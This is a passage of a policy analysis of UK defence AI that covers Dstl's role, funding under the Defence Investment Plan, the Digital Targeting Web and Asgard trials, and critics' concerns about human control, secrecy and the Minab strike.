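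A new Director General Innovation will manage both UKDI and Dstl. The ringfence should stop the Director General from using UKDI's money to cover a shortfall at Dstl, but the Plan describes no such protection for Dstl's AI research.

### State money for defence AI companies

Some public money for these companies comes from outside the MOD. The National Wealth Fund, a public investment body, put £25 million into the British engineering company Rowden, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. It was the fund's first defence investment, and Rowden was among the first companies to work with the AI taskforce.

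That investment dates from the first half of 2026. On 2 December 2026, Sovereign AI awarded Arondite a £3.1 million contract for software, which is closer to a purchase than to an investment in the company. Sovereign AI can also buy stakes in British firms. *Artificial Intelligence and Defence*, an answer from the government's science and technology department (DSIT), put Sovereign AI's backing at £500 million, but that money is for AI companies of all kinds.

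The National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which backs startups whose technology has both civilian and security uses, does not reserve a share for defence either, Narayan told Parliament in *National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2025). Counting the whole of either programme as military AI spending would be a mistake.

### Whether the MOD can afford the Plan

Analysts doubted the Plan's finances as soon as it came out. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research institute, calculated that the extra £15 billion averages £3.8 billion a year. Its *Initial response to the Defence Investment Plan* (2026) identified two remaining challenges, funding the increase and reaching the government's target of spending 3.5% of GDP on defence by 2035. Army Technology pointed out that the Plan gives clarity for four years, although the government had promised a decade.

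At a parliamentary committee hearing, the chair asked Pollard about the difference between the £28 billion gap and the £15 billion increase. The two figures may not be directly comparable. The MOD has also dropped some expensive plans, including two future classes of crewed warship, which it is replacing with a mix of crewed and uncrewed vessels.

In Hansard's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026), Jarvis answered that he had secured a large increase, that there was "more to do", and that defence would be the top priority at the next spending review. The Plan includes a reserve for inflation and overruns, which grows to 2% of the budget by 2029–30. Officials may start a new project only once the MOD's most senior civil servant judges it affordable.

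These are sensible precautions, but the Ministry of Defence is also counting on £10.7 billion of efficiency savings over the four years. By its own assessment, about £8.4 billion of this depends on plans at "lower maturity", meaning officials have not fully worked them out. If the savings fall short, the MOD will probably delay projects without signed contracts, because they are the cheapest to postpone. The targeting web still had no signed contracts in December 2025. The MOD has promised its first annual report on the Plan's progress by July 2027.

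## AI-assisted targeting and autonomy: trials and outside criticism

The digital targeting web is among the review's most ambitious plans for AI, and Dstl has worked on several parts of it. It is controversial because AI would help the armed forces choose what to attack. In the reviewers' example, a sensor on a ship or in space finds a target, the network shares the data, someone decides what to do, and an F-35 jet, a drone or a cyber operation acts.

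Noah Sylvia and Laurence Thomson wrote in RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* (October 2025) that most of the technology for the web already exists inside the MOD, but in systems that don't connect. The web is therefore mainly a set of connections and shared standards. Each service is contributing its own network: the Army's Project Asgard, the Royal Navy's Maritime Fighting Web and the RAF's Nexus.

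### Where AI helps and where a person decides

POST, the office that briefs Parliament on science and technology, gave a fuller example in May 2026. In it, a Royal Navy ship detects drones flying towards a British base on an island and destroys some of them. The network automatically passes data about the rest to a nearby headquarters, where staff confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to shoot them down. Troops at the base get the same data and prepare their own defences.

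In March 2026 the MOD used *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* to tell companies which parts of this process it wanted help with. Together, the book and POST's briefing give a fair idea of the intended division of labour.

| Step | What AI and other software would do | What a person would do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Pick out possible targets from sensor data and redirect drones to keep watching | Not specified |
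| Share | Combine many sources into one picture and control who has access | Not specified |
| Decide | Rank targets by risk and recommend a response | Check recommendations against the rules on using force, and authorise a response |
| Act | Match the target to a suitable weapon nearby | Order the attack, in POST's island example |

The MOD has not always been clear about the third step. It requires humans to stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this leaves the decisions to the machine. The MOD probably meant that AI should do the augmenting, because in the example that follows, human operators validate the AI's output. The wording should still be clearer in a guide for the companies that will build the system.

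In POST's other example, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms its position, and the system selects the best weapon nearby. POST similarly did not mention who authorises the shot.

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a RUSI paper by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), describes a technically possible process in which a drone checks a target found by a satellite and instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit, with no human involved. The paper also quotes slides that the MOD's targeting staff prepared for an industry event in March 2026, which listed "automation by default, human by exception" as a strategic principle. It is unclear from the quotation alone whether the principle applies only to handling data, which would be fairly uncontroversial.

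### Dstl's part in the web

Dstl's *Building the Digital Targeting Web* describes the laboratory's work on sensors, decisions and weapons. Software from its Reactive ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) project automatically creates surveillance tasks as targets appear and assigns them to available drones or other sensors. Dstl has demonstrated the software at a NATO exercise.

Another project, Machine Speed Command and Control, concerns headquarters planning. Dstl paid companies and universities to develop AI agents, then combined them with human staff in a prototype "Human Agent Collective". Dstl concluded that AI could transform this work, but it did not publish a comparison with an ordinary headquarters. Dstl also leads the development of lasers and other directed energy weapons, and of cyber and electromagnetic weapons. These weapons fit the reviewers' list of in-house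 priorities, which included novel weapons, much better than the AI projects do.

Dstl also develops standards that let different suppliers' products work together. It created SAPIENT, a standard for connecting AI-enabled sensors. The British Standards Institution published SAPIENT in July 2023, and many counter-drone systems now use it. A newer standard, the AI Passport, is meant to let the armed forces add an AI component to existing equipment without rebuilding that equipment.

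The standards may be Dstl's most useful contribution. A web with dozens of suppliers works only if their products can exchange data, and a government laboratory has less reason than a company to favour one supplier's format. But Dstl's influence over the standards isn't guaranteed. Sylvia and Thomson reported that the MOD would rely on industry experts to lead standard-setting for the web, and warned that suppliers might distort the process in their favour.

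Dstl helped Army headquarters create the concept for Asgard and define what users needed. This is the "intelligent customer" role ministers had in mind for the laboratory.

### What the trials have shown

In 2024, Dstl tested drones with AI at Project Convergence, an exercise with allied forces. The AI allowed a human operator to locate, disable and destroy ground targets. The trial also used the AI Passport and an American software kit to test whether British equipment could work with allied systems. Dstl described this as the first time that autonomous and AI-based sensing had operated in real time in a military setting, but gave no figures for speed or accuracy.

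The Army took a prototype of Asgard to Estonia in 2025 for the NATO exercise Hedgehog. Asgard is a communications and decision-making network for finding and striking targets at much greater distances. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* quotes a reporter at an MOD briefing that July, who described AI-powered fire control software and tools that recommended targets semi-autonomously. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* quotes the Army's wish to become "ten times more lethal", which is an aim and not a result from Estonia.

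The MOD has since given 26 companies contracts to develop Asgard. According to Computer Weekly, they include Oracle, BT and Faculty, the AI firm that took part in Dstl's AI experiments in 2022. Later trials include Exercise Arrcade Strike in May 2026 and a trial of a first version of the web itself with the UK Commando Force in Norway.

An exercise can show whether systems connect, how long a message takes to reach a gun crew, and whether tired soldiers can use the software, but it reveals much less about how the AI would perform against an enemy trying to fool it. Tollast and colleagues described what a British brigade would face if it fought a Russian combined arms army, which the head of the British Army wants it to be able to do. One such Russian army recently had 170 drone crews. Its headquarters alone would present at least 40 to 45 targets, in addition to air defences, artillery and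 supply units, and some targets would be close to civilians. The Russians could also send out false radio and radar signals to waste British surveillance and ammunition.

Exercise planners can imitate some of this with decoys and jamming, but they can't reproduce the pressure of a decision that may kill real civilians. A convincing test of the AI would have two headquarters, one with the software and one without, work on the same targets, and would count wrong identifications as well as minutes saved. Dstl's account of the 2024 and 2025 trials includes no such comparison.

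Sylvia and Thomson expected the real test of the web to be Steadfast Defender 2027, the next in a series of NATO's largest exercises.

### Whether the web will be ready on time

Ministers have applied the review's ambiguous 2026 date for a "minimum viable product" to the Digital Targeting Web itself. Pollard said the Ministry of Defence (MOD) aimed to deliver the "first elements" in 2026, but that the web should not be treated as a traditional procurement programme, in an answer reported in UK Defence Journal's *UK Digital Targeting Web minimum product due this year* (2026). About two weeks earlier, the MOD had told Parliament that it remained committed to a wider web by 2027.

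With less than a month of 2026 left, the trial in Norway is evidence that the MOD has a first version, though not that units can use it every day. But the phrase "first elements" is loose enough that the MOD could claim to have met the deadline with a fairly modest product.

Sylvia and Thomson understood the government to have promised full operational capability for the web by the end of 2027. The Defence Investment Plan leaves part of that capability until after 2030, so the MOD can deliver at most a partial web in 2027.

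Their four main doubts about delivery concerned organisation, procurement, funding and the lack of outcome measures. A year later Sylvia returned to the subject in RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published on 3 November 2026, and found "strong foundations" but remaining gaps. It is the most useful progress report available, though it is not an independent check on his earlier one.

Nobody had the power to make all the organisations involved cooperate. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command was responsible for the web's results, the National Armaments Director Group for the technology, and each service for its own targeting. The command could coordinate the others but had little authority to compel them. The MOD has since created a Defence Targeting Enterprise Office to organise the work across the forces. This helps, but in 2026 Sylvia's first recommendation was still to give the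 web's leaders more authority and resources.

The concern about procurement in 2025 was that the MOD had a history of asking for the wrong things because it did not understand the technology well enough. The Challenge Book is a reasonable response, since it describes problems and lets companies propose solutions. It also commits the MOD to modular designs and open standards, which should make suppliers easier to replace. However, companies need to know what those standards are, and in November 2026 Sylvia was still asking the MOD to publish them.

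Funding has improved the most. In 2025 the teams behind the web expected no dedicated money until 2027, which favoured large firms that could afford to work unpaid until then. The Plan now gives the web a budget from 2026–27. Sylvia still wanted clearer signals about what the MOD will buy, and small firms in particular need more than a four-year budget total to stay in business.

There has been little visible progress on measuring results. In 2025 officials said they aimed to increase targeting "scale, pace and precision by 2030", without saying by how much. The goal was much the same a year later, and Sylvia devised his own benchmarks. The slides from March 2026 did include a template for a numerical goal, "XX targets in XX time". Such a goal would be easy to measure, but it would reward the number of targets regardless of whether they were the right ones. The MOD could also count mistaken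 identifications and how often operators reject the AI's advice.

Older computer systems could also delay the web. POST noted that the digital backbone was behind schedule, and Sylvia and Thomson wrote that the MOD lacked a clear picture of its own computer systems.

### The dispute over human control

The MOD says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon. Its policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. According to POST, Britain does not currently use lethal weapons that act without human intervention. The MOD added more detailed rules in 2024 in a policy called Dependable AI, or JSP 936. Its *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) presents JSP 936 as the basis for responsible use of AI across the ministry.

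Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, called the phrase about human involvement "vague to the point of meaninglessness" in *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system*. This goes a little too far. It makes sense for the required involvement to vary, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while planners may have days to consider an attack on a building. But the group is right that an outsider cannot tell from the phrase how much time or information an operator must have, which makes it hard to say what would count as a breach.

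The critics' most troubling example is an American strike that hit a school in Minab during the 2026 war with Iran, reportedly killing more than 150 civilians, most of them children. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) relayed reports that an algorithm had identified the target, that the data may have been out of date, and that human checks failed to catch the error. According to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, officials told Bloomberg that some staff at the American command relied too much on the AI in their targeting software.

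If these reports are right, human involvement did not prevent the mistake. British forces may have different software, training and rules, so the case does not show that they would make the same one. But it makes the promise that a human will always check the AI's work less reassuring, because an operator is a weak safeguard when they have a minute to approve a recommendation and have already seen the software be right a hundred times.

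British commanders would be under similar pressure in a large war. Tollast and colleagues wrote that ministers and senior officers are used to overseeing sensitive strikes closely, but could not do so with hundreds of strikes a day. Most decisions would have to pass to mid-level or junior commanders. This would be true without AI, but AI makes it more likely by producing more targets.

The same authors criticised another principle from the MOD's slides, that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". They objected that legal reviews and technical checks add steps, which inherently slow a process down. On a more charitable reading, the principle could mean that lawyers approve some kinds of target in advance and software keeps the records, so that the same checks take less time. Even so, a safeguard has to be able to stop an attack, and a rule that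 it must never slow things down encourages staff to skip it. Thales, Leonardo and two other companies helped fund the paper. If this biased the authors, it was probably in favour of faster and more automated targeting.

Critics also object to secrecy, and this complaint is better documented. The MOD refused to give details when Drone Wars UK compiled a list of British military AI programmes for *Killing By Code*. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), an article for the research and campaign group Action on Armed Violence, warned that secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors put human control in doubt. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since an enemy who knew how the software recognised a tank could disguise one, but that would not justify withholding a rough error rate or the rules for investigating mistakes.

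Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’* describes a freedom of information case about the only civilian death that Britain has accepted causing in ten years of bombing Islamic State. The tribunal ruled for the MOD, but the judges criticised the absence of any published procedure on civilian harm. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, made a broader criticism than the judges did, that the MOD fails to record such harm. The MOD needs reliable counts of civilian deaths to tell whether AI targeting software has reduced them.

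The 26 Asgard contracts also show that the MOD relies on contractors. The claim that this weakens human control is an inference, since soldiers can command a system that a company built. Dependence on foreign suppliers may be the greater risk. Cole and Wilkinson reported anxiety in Westminster that the United States might use "kill switches" to disable technology that British forces rely on. In the Challenge Book, the MOD responds by insisting that the web work with any supplier and that the MOD keep control of how its data is organised.

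The Ministry of Defence (MOD) set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to provide outside ethical advice, with members from universities, industry and civil society. The panel had no power to make decisions and was supposed to meet several times a year. The MOD's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record that it met on 4 December 2025 for the first time since February. In those ten months the MOD announced the targeting web and took Asgard to Estonia. The panel can't have given much collective advice on either decision as it happened, though the gap does not prove that anyone ignored ethical concerns.

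Dstl had some part in this oversight. An AI scientist and a human factors specialist from the laboratory attended the panel's September 2024 meeting, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024). The Minab reports suggest that targeting software needs human factors research, which covers how people use and misuse machines.

It is less clear who will test the finished web. Cole and Wilkinson want testing to be mandatory. In the Challenge Book, the MOD asked companies how to test the web's models and keep an auditable record of decisions. It also proposed automatic reviews each time the software changes. The MOD's questions are good, but suppliers have an interest in the answers. Dstl has tested prototypes for the web and would be an obvious choice to check the suppliers' work, but the Challenge Book does not give it that job.
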